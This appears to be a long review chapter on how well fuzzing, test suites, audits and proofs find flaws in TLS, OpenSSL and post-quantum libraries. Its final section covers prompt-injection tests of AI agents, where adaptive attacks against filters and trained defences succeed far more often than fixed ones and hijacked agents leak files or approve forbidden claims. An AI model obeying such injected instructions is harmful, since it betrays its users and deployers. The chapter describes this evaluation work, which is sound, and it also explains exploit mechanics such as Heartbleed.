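A crash is easy to detect, but a library that accepts a forged certificate keeps running normally. Differential fuzzers look for such errors by giving several programs the same input and comparing the results. In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014) split about 243,000 real certificates into parts and recombined them into more than eight million new ones. Each part was realistic, but often no legitimate authority would issue the combination. The TLS libraries' results differed in 208 distinct ways.

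Some of the disagreements revealed serious flaws. For example, GnuTLS and MatrixSSL let anyone with a valid certificate in an old format act as a certificate authority and issue certificates for any other website. Both libraries had handled ordinary certificates correctly, so this is another example of the second gap. However, a disagreement doesn't show which library is right, and comparing libraries misses mistakes they share, as happened in the QUIC comparison.

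### Heartbleed

The heartbeat extension to TLS lets one side of a connection check that the other is still responding. One side sends a short piece of data and its length, and the other sends the same data back. OpenSSL added the extension in version 1.0.1, in March 2012. OpenSSL's code returned as many bytes as the request stated, without checking that the request had contained that many. If the stated length was too large, the reply included up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to the request in memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

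Ordinary tests of the heartbeat extension passed because an honest partner always states the true length and gets the right reply. A fuzzer that sent false lengths could also have missed the flaw if it only watched for crashes, because reading a little too far in memory seldom causes one. The flaw was easy to reach. Somorovsky notes in *Systematic Fuzzing and Testing of TLS Libraries* that the vulnerable version accepted heartbeats even before encryption had started.

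Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a company that grew out of PROTOS, independently found Heartbleed in the spring of 2014, two years after the flawed code was released. Mehta found it by reading OpenSSL's source code, and the Codenomicon engineers found it while improving their commercial fuzzer's ability to spot replies that leaked data. A year later, the journalist Hanno Böck showed that a free general-purpose fuzzer could find the flaw within hours when combined with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it touches memory outside its buffers. The difficulty had therefore been in noticing that the reply was wrong, since the necessary input was easy to generate.

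### Repairs that introduced new flaws

Most of a TLS connection is encrypted, which makes it hard to fuzz. If a fuzzer alters an encrypted message, the checksum no longer matches and the library discards the message before reading it. TLS-Attacker, which Somorovsky released in 2016, carries out the handshake itself and can change any field before encrypting the message. It then computes the rest of the message to match.

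It tests a server in two stages. First it tries known cryptographic attacks and compares the server's error messages. Then it looks for memory errors by finding which fields affect the handshake, changing those fields at random, and then adding or removing whole messages. For libraries written in C or C++, it uses AddressSanitizer to detect failures. For other libraries, it checks whether the handshake followed a permitted sequence. On a laptop, it ran 166,000 handshakes an hour against a test version of OpenSSL.

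One flaw Somorovsky found in OpenSSL had been introduced by a faulty repair. Older TLS ciphers add padding to fill each message's last block. If a server reveals whether the padding in an altered message was valid, an attacker can send many altered messages and gradually work out what the original said. In 2013, an attack called Lucky 13 showed that tiny differences in response time could reveal this. OpenSSL's developers rewrote the check to always take the same time, but they left out a test of the message's length. On computers with built-in support for the AES cipher, the server then gave a different error message for certain invalid messages, so an attacker could learn about the padding without precise timing.

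This flaw went unnoticed for nearly three years, although OpenSSL was by then the main target of TLS researchers. Valid messages still decrypted correctly, so tests that used only valid messages passed. While trying to repair the same weakness, MatrixSSL's developers introduced a buffer overflow, a flaw that allows writing outside the intended memory. Somorovsky argues that negative tests would have warned developers about several such flaws before release. The faulty OpenSSL repair is an example of the second gap, and the original timing leak, which did not show in outputs, is an example of the third.

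*TLS-Anvil* (Maehren, Nieting and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to combinations of settings, since a library may follow a rule with one cipher and break it with another. TLS-Anvil first detects which settings a library supports. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so it then uses combinatorial methods, as the hash-function researchers had, to cover the interactions between settings with a manageable number of tests.

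In thirteen libraries, it found two new exploitable flaws, both in MatrixSSL, and five problems that affected a connection's cryptography. It also found 15 interoperability problems, 116 cases of incorrect error handling and 100 other issues. Most of these departures from the standard were not known to be dangerous, so a count of failed tests is a poor measure of a library's security.

### Planting flaws to test the fuzzer

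Researchers who prove protocols secure often use an attacker model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. The attacker in this model can read, block or send any message on the network, but can't decrypt anything without the key. Puffin, a fuzzer by Ammann and colleagues, generates its tests from this model. It describes each message as a formula made of pieces the attacker could have, such as a particular certificate signed with a particular key. It changes the formula and then computes the actual message from it, so the encryption is still correct.

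Puffin also looks for violations of security rules. Code added to the library outputs what each side has recorded about the connection, including whose certificate it accepted. If the two records conflict, Puffin reports a violation even if nothing has crashed. Ammann and colleagues had already used Puffin to find four new vulnerabilities in the wolfSSL library.

Lenaerts (2026), in *Extending Puffin and Dolev-Yao Based Fuzzing to MbedTLS*, adapted the Puffin fuzzer to MbedTLS, a compact TLS library used in a version of OpenVPN made for the Dutch government. If a fuzzer finds nothing, either the code is sound or the fuzzer can't detect its flaws. To check whether Puffin could detect flaws, Lenaerts planted 21 defects, one at a time, and generally stopped after about three million attempts if Puffin had not found the defect.

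| Kind of planted defect | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 9 | 9 |
| Memory errors behind a complex series of steps | 5 | 4 |
| Errors in protocol logic | 5 | 1 |
| Timing leak and race condition | 2 | 0 |

Puffin found each of the nine simpler memory errors in fewer than 10,000 attempts, although it found one of them only after Lenaerts added a second error detector. It did much worse on protocol logic, which its attacker model was supposed to help with. It missed two defects, copied from real flaws in wolfSSL, that let a client skip authentication. With two others, it kept raising false alarms and never reached the planted code, partly because its rule about choosing ciphers was stricter than the TLS standard. It could detect one of these when Lenaerts restricted the library to TLS 1.2. It found the remaining defect after Lenaerts switched off the checks that caused false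 alarms. Lenaerts had not expected it to find the timing leak or the race condition.

Lenaerts then ran Puffin on MbedTLS 3.6.4 without planted defects. After seven million attempts, it had reported only three timeouts, none of which recurred when Lenaerts repeated the input. The share of the code it reached rose from 14.2% to 30.5%. That figure understates its coverage of the handshake because the total includes functions that the test program never calls.

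Lenaerts concludes that MbedTLS, to the extent tested, has no defects of these types. This is reasonable for memory errors in the code that Puffin reached. The run provides little evidence about protocol logic, since Puffin missed four of the five logic defects that Lenaerts knew were there.

### Tests written from published attacks

Many attacks on cryptographic software exploit the same few mistakes, and programmers who don't read the research literature tend to repeat them. Bleichenbacher and Duong (2016) announced Project Wycheproof, a set of tests based on these attacks. They named it after Mount Wycheproof in Australia, which they describe as the smallest mountain in the world, because they wanted an achievable goal.

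At its launch, the project had over 80 tests, which had uncovered more than 40 security bugs. In some widely used libraries, the bugs let an attacker recover a private key. The first tests were in Java, whose common cryptographic interface let one suite test several libraries. The team was also converting the tests into test vectors for other programming languages. Many of these vectors are negative tests, such as a signature with a number outside the permitted range.

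Bleichenbacher and Duong warned that passing the tests "does not imply that the library is secure", only that it resists the attacks the tests are designed to detect. Volunteers now maintain the test vectors through the Community Cryptography Specification Project, and developers can run them automatically after every code change.

Testers still find flaws in popular software with the suite. In November 2025, the security company Trail of Bits described two it had found with Wycheproof in elliptic, a JavaScript library with more than ten million downloads a week. The library rejected some valid signatures, which is the first gap, and accepted altered versions of others, which is the second. The test vectors were public and free, so elliptic's developers could have found both flaws themselves.

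### Flaws that AI systems found in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is among the most heavily tested cryptographic libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers on it for most of the past decade, and many researchers have examined its code. In August 2025, the security company AISLE began searching it with an AI system that analyses source code. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that the system found three of the four vulnerabilities OpenSSL announced in September 2025, all twelve in January 2026 and five of the seven in April. Some of the January flaws dated back to 1998.

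AISLE sells this system, but OpenSSL's records support its account. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's researchers with all twelve January flaws, one of them jointly with someone outside AISLE. OpenSSL rated one flaw High, one Moderate and ten Low. AISLE also reported six bugs that the developers fixed before releasing the code.

Other AI companies have contributed since then. In June 2026, OpenSSL (2026) credited Thai Duong, the co-founder of Wycheproof, with finding a High-severity memory error while working with Anthropic and its model Claude. The error occurred when software checked certain signed messages, and it affected every OpenSSL version back to 1.0.2. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN858* (2026) reproduces an August advisory in which OpenSSL credited Trail of Bits, in collaboration with OpenAI, with finding two Low-severity flaws.

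The table describes four of the 2026 flaws. OpenSSL credits the first two to AISLE and the other two to Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, but does not say whether Gaynor used AI.

| Where the flaw was | What the code did | What a test needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading encrypted messages (High) | Copied a value into a fixed space without checking its length | An overlong value | 2 |
| Command-line signing tool (Low) | Signed only the first 16 MB of a longer file and reported success | A longer file, checked with other software | 1 |
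| AES-GCM-SIV decryption (Low) | Accepted forged messages that had no encrypted content | A forged empty message | 2 |
| One form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange (Low) | Checked the other side's value against a number that the other side had supplied | A value sent with a false number | 2 |

A fuzzer with AddressSanitizer is good at detecting errors like the first one. This flaw had been in OpenSSL since version 3.0, released in 2021, so the fuzzers probably never sent that code a message that would trigger it. The other three cause no crash, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss them however long it ran. Even a test that signs a file and then verifies it could miss the signing flaw, because the tool ignored the same part of the file both times.

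Years of fuzzing had therefore left two kinds of flaw: memory errors in code the fuzzers did not reach and logic errors they could not detect. Most of the remaining flaws were minor or affected rarely used features, as one would expect if earlier testing had removed the more obvious ones.

The flaws also show how little of a library a FIPS 140 certificate may cover. In its January, April, June and August releases, OpenSSL announced 45 flaws in version 3.6. Only three, including the Diffie–Hellman flaw in the table, affected its FIPS module, the part intended for validation. Most of the others were in code for file formats and network protocols, which is outside the module but may be used by the same customers. This is an example of the fifth gap, in which the deployed system is larger than the tested one.

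These results can't show how AI compares with other methods, because the credits rarely state which tools people used and several people often found the same flaw. Four people separately reported one of the June flaws between 12 March and 28 May 2026, although it had been in the code since version 3.0. Attackers could presumably have found it too. AI systems also produce many worthless reports. According to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports because so many were AI-generated spam. AISLE had reported five genuine vulnerabilities to them in the same period.

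The AI searches have not found everything either. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) describes a flaw that Laurent Gaffie of Secorizon reported in August 2026. DTLS resends a handshake message if no reply arrives in time. If this happened while a larger message was only partly sent, OpenSSL could send leftover memory to the other side unencrypted. The flaw affected versions back to 1.0.2. Triggering it requires a delay at the right moment, so a test program that always accepts data immediately would never find it. OpenSSL has not said whether an attacker can cause the delay.

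### What a clean fuzzing run supports

Applying the 3/n rule from earlier to Lenaerts's clean run of seven million attempts gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 2.3 million. This limit applies only to inputs like those Puffin generates and to failures it can detect. It is also approximate, because the rule assumes independent attempts and the fuzzer bases new attempts on earlier ones.

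The planted defects make the result easier to interpret, but there were few of them. Puffin found all nine simple memory errors. A tool that misses 28% of such errors would still find nine out of nine about 5% of the time, so Puffin's true miss rate could be that high even if the planted errors were typical of real ones.

A clean run therefore gives reasonable assurance that someone using the same fuzzer in the same way, for a similar time, won't quickly find a flaw. This is useful because many attackers use public tools. A clean run gives much less assurance against an attacker with a different tool. AISLE reports that another system built by Fort found real vulnerabilities in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD after Anthropic's Mythos model had already scanned them.

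Suites of known attacks have a different weakness. They are always late, because someone has to discover and publish an attack, someone else has to turn it into a test, and developers then have to run that test on every part of the library that could have the flaw. The last step can take decades. The Diffie–Hellman flaw of June 2026 allowed a type of attack that researchers published in 1997.

Even a new test may be too narrow. In June 2026, OpenSSL announced fixes for two ciphers that could accept forged empty messages. In July, Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology reported a similar flaw in two other ciphers. A test written only for the first two would have missed it. Because the test vectors in such suites are public, developers can also fix only the cases they cover and leave related ones unfixed, which is a mild form of the sixth gap.

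Sometimes only a small group can write the test, as with the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. New algorithms, including the post-quantum schemes meant to replace older ones, also have fewer published attacks from which to write tests, because researchers have had less time to attack their implementations.

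## Post-quantum libraries: known-answer tests, proofs and audits compared

ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public network, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST standardised them in 2024 after an eight-year competition, in which they were called Kyber and Dilithium. Most of the traffic handled by the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, according to its *ML-DSA will have to do*. Programmers have written dozens of implementations in a few years, and others have tested, proved and audited many of them, so we can compare several kinds of evidence on the same small group of programs.

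### A flaw that both official versions shared

Dilithium's designers submitted two implementations to NIST in 2017, a plain reference version and a faster one for particular processors. To sign a message, the software expands a short random seed into a long list of secret numbers, which hide the private key inside the signature. The code should have computed and stored each number in turn, but two segments were in the wrong order, so it computed two numbers and then stored the second one twice. The designers announced the flaw in 2018, after Peter Pessl reported it, and warned that an attacker could easily recover the private key.

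Bernstein's *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (June 2026) showed how bad the same mistake would be in software for the final standard. Given a public key and two signatures, his program took about a second on a laptop to recover enough information to forge signatures on any message.

The flaw affected every signature, so a shortage of test inputs can't explain why it was missed. Interoperability tests missed it because a verifier has no access to the secret numbers. It checks only that the signature matches the message and the public key, and signatures made with repeated numbers still pass. This is another example of the third gap.

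A known-answer test with a correct stored answer would have exposed the mistake, because different secret numbers give a different signature. NIST required each team to supply known-answer tests, in which a fixed stream of bytes replaces the random ones so that the output is repeatable. But the stored answers contained the mistake too, which is the fourth gap, a wrong expected answer. Checking against the fast version didn't help either, because its programmers had started from a copy of the reference version.

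Bernstein recommends a stricter comparison, which checks the production code's outputs against those of a second implementation written from the specification, using the same fixed random bytes for both. The second implementation can be in a language such as Python and doesn't need to be fast. Many mistakes in C code come from attempts to make it fast, and in his experience an independent script seldom shares them, though he has found no study that measures this. The Classic McEliece team already checks the official software for its post-quantum scheme this way.

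### Would today's tests catch it?

Bernstein argues that many libraries would still miss such a flaw. Their tests generate a key, sign a message and verify the signature, and perhaps exchange signatures with another library. ML-DSA signing is random by default, so a library can compare its signatures with stored ones only if its developers have provided a way to fix the randomness. Many of the test suites he examined did not make this comparison. He also had trouble applying Wycheproof's signing vectors to his own ML-DSA script, and reported that Wycheproof had no tests for key generation.

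Filippo Valsorda, who works on the cryptography in the Go programming language, replied the next day on the mailing list of the group that maintains TLS. He wrote that any known-answer test of a signing function would catch the 2017 flaw and the three similar flaws Bernstein had constructed. NIST publishes suitable test vectors, which Bernstein's paper does not mention. Valsorda added that Wycheproof's vectors do cover key generation, since they include a seed and the public key it should produce. Kobeissi (2026), whose findings Bernstein had cited, sided with Valsorda and called for better known-answer tests.

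Valsorda and Bernstein agree that a known-answer test with correct answers would catch these flaws, but they disagree about how many developers run one. Valsorda is right about the tests now available, but his argument depends on the answers coming from a source other than the code under test. In 2017 the faulty software passed a known-answer test. Bernstein doesn't give a count of the libraries that lack proper tests. Products that go through NIST's algorithm validation should be less prone to this kind of flaw, because they have to match NIST's answers.

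Those answers also have gaps. ML-DSA often discards a candidate signature and starts again, for any of several reasons. In *ML-DSA*, a post on a NIST forum, Stephan reported that the official sample vectors he had looked at covered only two of these paths through the code, although the guidance for FIPS 140 requires a module's self-test to cover them all. Bernstein describes another ML-DSA library that occasionally produced signatures that did not conform to the standard. Its developers had run known-answer tests before release, but on too few inputs to trigger the fault.

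### Signing twice

For bugs that get past the tests, Bernstein proposes signing each message with both ML-DSA and an older scheme, such as Ed25519, and accepting the message only if both signatures are valid. An attacker would then usually have to break both schemes.

Bernstein estimates the size of the benefit. He expects about 50 new ML-DSA libraries, totaling 100,000 to 200,000 lines of code. The survey by Blessing and others, described earlier, found 0.45 vulnerabilities per thousand lines added to NSS and 1.187 per thousand added to OpenSSL. At those rates the new code would start with between 45 and 237 vulnerabilities, and Bernstein uses 100, or two per library. If one in eight is severe, about a quarter of the libraries start with a severe flaw. In his model, after some patching, attackers can break 18% of ML-DSA keys in 2027, compared with 1.6% of Ed25519 keys and about 4% of keys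 that use both.

If the two schemes failed independently, only 0.3% of the double keys would be breakable. Bernstein's figure is much higher because he assumes that a fifth of severe flaws, such as buffer overflows, give the attacker control of the whole program and so let the attacker skip both checks. For the same reason, he doesn't choose between signing twice and staying with Ed25519 alone for now. The only option he firmly rejects is using ML-DSA by itself.

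These estimates are based on the record of cryptographic libraries in general. For Dilithium, Bernstein counts one severe flaw, from 2017, and eight later vulnerability announcements, none of them severe. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, expects "exceedingly few bugs" because he thinks ML-KEM and ML-DSA are much easier to implement securely than their predecessors and have better tests. He also thinks that working out how to handle double keys would waste time needed for the migration.

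Westerbaan (2026) accepts that adding an older signature to a post-quantum one helps when an implementation is faulty, but objects to the number of choices. He lists 33 post-quantum signature options that TLS has or is likely to have soon, most of them pairs. For each pair, people must agree on the old scheme, the new one and how to combine them, and they remain exposed to quantum attacks while they argue. The old signature also gives no protection against someone with a quantum computer, so he would rather put the effort into testing and verifying the new code.

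The disagreement is therefore mostly about dates and costs. Westerbaan sees insistence on double signatures as a bet that quantum attacks are far away. Bernstein expects secret attacks as early as 2029, but thinks the first machines will be so expensive that a large attacker could break only about 33,000 Ed25519 keys that year. If he is right about the expense, the old signature stays useful for years after the first attack. Besides bugs, signing twice also guards against a break in the scheme itself, which no test of an implementation does. Researchers had broken 48% of the first-round proposals in NIST's competition by 2023, according to the RFC Editor's *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*.

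### Adding the missing negative tests

*Hard-to-Find Bugs in a Post-Quantum Age* (Steinbach, Rønne and Großschädl) reports that NIST supplied only basic known-answer tests during the competition, without hostile inputs, and that several flawed implementations survived more than one round of evaluation. Volunteers began to fill the gap before the standards were final. Valsorda (2023), in *ML-KEM negative, intermediate, and edge case test vectors*, announced a set that included invalid public keys. An ML-KEM public key is largely a list of numbers from 0 to 3328, each stored in 12 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4095. Software should reject any key containing a number above 3328. Valsorda's vectors cover all 767 forbidden values and every position in the key.

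Other vectors in the set are valid but would rarely occur by chance. ML-KEM expands a public seed into numbers by reading a hash function's output 12 bits at a time and discarding any value above 3328. Filling one polynomial, a list of 256 numbers, takes about 470 bytes on average. Valsorda found seeds that need 575 bytes, which happens about once in 275 billion tries. Sophie Schmieg of Google searched longer and reached 591 bytes.

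Bernstein objected that such tests could give false comfort. A programmer might reserve a fixed amount of space and increase it until the tests pass. An attacker could then search longer than the testers did and find a seed that needs more space. This would be a case of the sixth gap, in which software is fitted to the test. Bernstein suggested replacing the hash function during testing with one that returns the worst possible values.

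Schmieg thought the mistake unlikely, because the natural way to write this code is a loop with no fixed limit. She worried more that an attacker might be able to use the means of swapping the hash function if it remained in the finished product. She had the same concern about known-answer tests that let the caller supply the randomness, since developers who don't understand a function argument often set it to zero. Bernstein prefers to replace the library's central random-number generator during tests. This avoids adding a randomness argument to every function, but it works only if the library has such a generator and lets testers replace it.

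The same discussion revealed a small shared mistake. In February 2024, Francisco Vial-Prado found that Schmieg's draft vectors for key generation did not match his implementation until he moved part of the random input. Schmieg's code and the reference implementation both drew two random values in the opposite order from the draft standard, so her code had passed the official vectors. Nobody had noticed the swap, which did not harm security, until Vial-Prado compared her vectors with a program written from the text of the standard. Bernstein recommends this kind of comparison.

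### Proofs and what they left out

A formal proof covers every input, unlike these samples. Firefox and OpenSSH use libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen develops in Rust. A tool called hax translates parts of the code into F\*, a language for proofs. Developers write a specification, a mathematical description of what the code should compute, and F\* checks whether the translated code matches it. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance".

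*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related encryption library. Nine were in code that no proof covered. One of them made the code give different results on different kinds of processor and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another let a counter return to zero, so the software could reuse a value that must never repeat.

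Two more flaws were in the code that decides whether an ML-DSA signature is valid. A signature contains numbers that must stay below a limit, which is 130,994 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Someone had doubled a constant, so the code compared the numbers with 262,066 instead. The format cannot hold a number larger than 131,072, so the check could never fail. The other check used the count from the previous row of a table instead of the current one. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) warns that this second flaw could help a forger. Bernstein does not count either flaw as severe, because neither is known to let an attacker sign a new message. Cryspen merged fixes for both on 4 March 2026. Both flaws are examples of the second gap, and also of the fifth, because users ran more code than the proofs covered.

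The remaining four errors were in the specifications and proofs themselves.

- In ML-KEM, the specification for expanding compressed numbers rounded wrongly. At the coarsest setting it turned 0 into 832, where the correct answer is 0.
- The specification for ML-KEM encryption left out a conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial.
- A statement in an ML-KEM proof claimed that 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit.
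- In ML-DSA, the specification of a multiplication instruction multiplied the first number by itself and ignored the second.

None of these changed what the software computed, so "vulnerability" is a strong word for them. They do more damage to the claim that the code was verified. If the code is right and its specification is wrong, an attempt to prove that they match should fail and reveal the error. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* explains why this did not happen with the three ML-KEM errors. Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs. In at least one case this was done to save time, yet Cryspen's status page listed that module as fully verified. Checking every proof would still have missed the multiplication error, because the definition of multiplication was hidden from the solver and its properties were stated as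 assumptions.

A wrong specification is another example of the fourth gap, but it involves a formula instead of a stored output. Ordinary test vectors are an effective way to find such errors when developers can run the specification as a program. A single ML-KEM vector would almost certainly have exposed the missing conversion.

### The developers' reply

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen on 12 February, after the first reports but before Symbolic Software published the errors in specifications and proofs. He wrote that the guarantees had only ever applied to the verified modules and that the company documented which modules were verified. Nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He took the blame for a bug in a fallback routine that his newer Arm machines never ran, apparently the bug that affected Signal. He also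 wrote that every change to the code had to pass verification again before Cryspen merged it. Symbolic Software's account of the build system contradicts this for the modules it examined.

Bhargavan's best evidence is the record of HACL\*, an older verified library that he helped to build and that Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified F\* sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, which makes up little more than 1% of the total, typically on processors that the developers had not tested. Bhargavan gives no exact count, and this is the developers' own account, but it fits Kobeissi's finding that nine of the thirteen flaws lay outside the proofs.

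Bhargavan also lists what must still be trusted after a proof, including the proof tools, the compilers and the system libraries. Compilers are a particular problem for timing, because they may turn source code that takes the same time for every secret into code that doesn't. Cryspen offers no proof that the compiled program avoids this problem.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Symbolic Software sells audits and Cryspen sells verified software. Kobeissi does not reject proofs. He compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. However, the projects differed greatly in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether their automated builds ran them.

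### Crucible: 129 tests, many of them skipped

In March 2026, Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, turned the mistakes it had found in audits into a test suite called *Crucible*. The suite has 78 tests for ML-KEM and 51 for ML-DSA. The firm ran them on 15 implementations and found two departures from the standard but no vulnerabilities.

Three implementations accepted an ML-KEM public key containing 3329, the smallest forbidden value. One of them was the designers' reference code, which is older than the rule forbidding such values. Valsorda's test vectors for this mistake had been public for more than two years. Bouncy Castle, a Java library, accepted a private key that was one byte too short. Both mistakes are examples of the second gap.

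For most libraries, the clean results cover only part of the suite, because many of the tests examine intermediate steps and most libraries expose only the final result. Eleven of the fourteen implementations in the ML-KEM results skipped 45 of the 78 tests for this reason. Libcrux and the firm's own library, Kyber-K2SO, skipped 24. Only the reference implementation the firm built alongside the suite ran all 78. Amazon's library and wolfCrypt, which is common in small devices, each passed 33 tests, or 42% of the set.

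Skipping matters less for some mistakes than for others. If a library left out one of the main mathematical steps, nearly all its outputs would be wrong and any known-answer test would fail. A fault in how the software draws secret numbers may not cause such a failure, as the Dilithium case showed, and this sampling was among the steps that most libraries hid.

The 15 implementations are not fully independent either. One is a wrapper around another, and a third ships inside two more. Symbolic Software based the tests on its own audits, so they also reflect the mistakes that one firm had already seen. But the firm had no obvious interest in a reassuring result, and it reported good results for a library it had spent weeks criticising. Those results are compatible with the earlier criticism, because Cryspen had by then merged fixes for the two signature checks, and running the software cannot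 reveal an error in a specification that is never executed.

### Testing properties, and measuring time

*Finding Bugs and Features Using Cryptographically-Informed Functional Testing* (Fenzi, Gilcher and Virdia, 2026) applies the method of the SHA-3 competition study to post-quantum key exchange and signatures. The method checks general properties instead of stored answers. For example, if an encrypted message is changed, the receiver should not end up with the same key.

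Tests of several versions of LibOQS, a collection of post-quantum software, from different stages of NIST's competition revealed crashes and memory errors. They also revealed key-exchange schemes that let an attacker alter an encrypted message without detection, although their designers had claimed protection against this. Conventional fuzzing of LibOQS and another collection seemed less effective at finding either kind of bug. Because the tests covered many candidate schemes, the results provide little evidence about ML-KEM and ML-DSA in particular. The tests would probably have missed the Dilithium flaw, because the affected signatures still verified and still changed with the seed.

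Timing leaks require yet another method. Some Kyber software divided a secret number, and on many processors the time a division takes depends on the number. The KyberSlash attack used this variation to recover private keys, although all the outputs were correct, as with the YubiKey. Steinbach and colleagues expect such leaks to be among the main problems in post-quantum code. Carrying mistakes, like the one in OpenSSL's squaring routine, account for more than 30% of the hard-to-find bugs they collected in older cryptography. These mistakes are rare in the new schemes, where each number usually fits into one machine word.

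### Which method found which flaw

| Flaw | What revealed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Draft ML-KEM vectors with two random values swapped | A second implementation, written from the standard | 4 |
| ML-DSA signature checks in libcrux that were too weak | An audit that compared the code with the standard | 2, 5 |
| Wrong specifications and a false proof in libcrux | An audit that read the specifications and build settings | 4 |
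| ML-KEM keys with forbidden values or the wrong length | Negative tests in Crucible | 2 |
| Undetected changes to encrypted messages in LibOQS | Tests of general properties | 2 |

Proofs look worse than they are because they do not appear in the middle column. When a proof fails during development, the programmer fixes the code and nobody publishes a report, whereas audits and test suites get credit for every flaw they find in released software.

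At the rates that Blessing and others found for NSS and OpenSSL, 135,000 lines of ordinary code would have started with about 60 to 160 vulnerabilities. HACL\*'s developers report two errors in specifications and an unstated number of bugs in the connecting code. The comparison is rough because generated code is not equivalent to handwritten code line for line, and the developers' count may be incomplete. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the proofs prevented many bugs that tests would otherwise have had to find.

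## AI agents under fixed attacks, adaptive attackers and real use

Nobody has a proof like HACL\*'s for a language model, so most of the evidence about an agent's security comes from attacking it. Testers can run a fixed set of attacks, like a conformance suite, or let people or programs keep changing their attacks until one works. Several teams have run both kinds of test on the same agents, and the attack success rates sometimes differ by more than 70 percentage points.

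### Old and new attacks on the same agent

AgentDojo, a test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich, gives an agent simulated tools and ordinary tasks in four settings, including an office workspace and a bank. Some of the material the agent reads contains a prompt injection, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran the suite on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

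The testers developed the new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and measured their success on others, so the 81% does not come from tailoring attacks to the test cases. The attacks also worked in the other three settings. They are an example of the second gap, inputs that the suite's developers had never tried.

Both rates are for single attempts. When CAISI repeated the attacks for five injected tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

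Developers often add a defence to the model, such as a filter that looks for injected instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model. The researchers used programs that propose an attack, measure its success and revise it. They also held a contest with over 500 participants.

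The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. Against two defences that change the prompt to make the user's request stand out, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time. Because a search can try many attacks on one test case, these rates are closer to the share of scenarios in which some attack succeeded than to the share of attempts that succeeded. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers, taken together, in all of them.

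Developers had trained or tuned several of these defences on known attacks, so their good results on similar attacks partly reflect the sixth gap, a system fitted to the test. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Many real attackers would use less, and the researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. But they argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is far less secure than a good cipher.

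### Learning from failure or just trying again

An adaptive attacker usually makes more attempts than a fixed test does, so a higher success rate could come from the extra attempts or from the adaptation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, separated these two effects. In its 21 scenarios, a model does office work, such as reviewing expense claims, while an attacker controls part of what the model reads. A program checks the model's answer for a forbidden result, such as approval of a particular claim.

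Three models each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing played five contests in every scenario, for a total of 945. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones. The table shows the share of contests in which the attacker succeeded.

| Defender | In the first round | Within 15 rounds |
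|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended.

To isolate the effect of learning, they ran three of the scenarios again with two kinds of attacker, both allowed 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 for attackers who could not. This is the clearest evidence that feedback itself helps attackers, although it covers only three scenarios. Memory also helps the defender. In another experiment, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against a defender that forgot each round and in 17 of 54 against one that remembered. A real attacker can often get around the defender's memory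 by opening a new session.

The gap between the first and fifteenth rounds is partly due to the design, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to let attacks succeed over several rounds. The defenders had no real tools, so a successful attack produced a forbidden answer rather than a stolen file. A broader scoring rule that searched the whole output for protected information raised the number of successes from 108 to 152.

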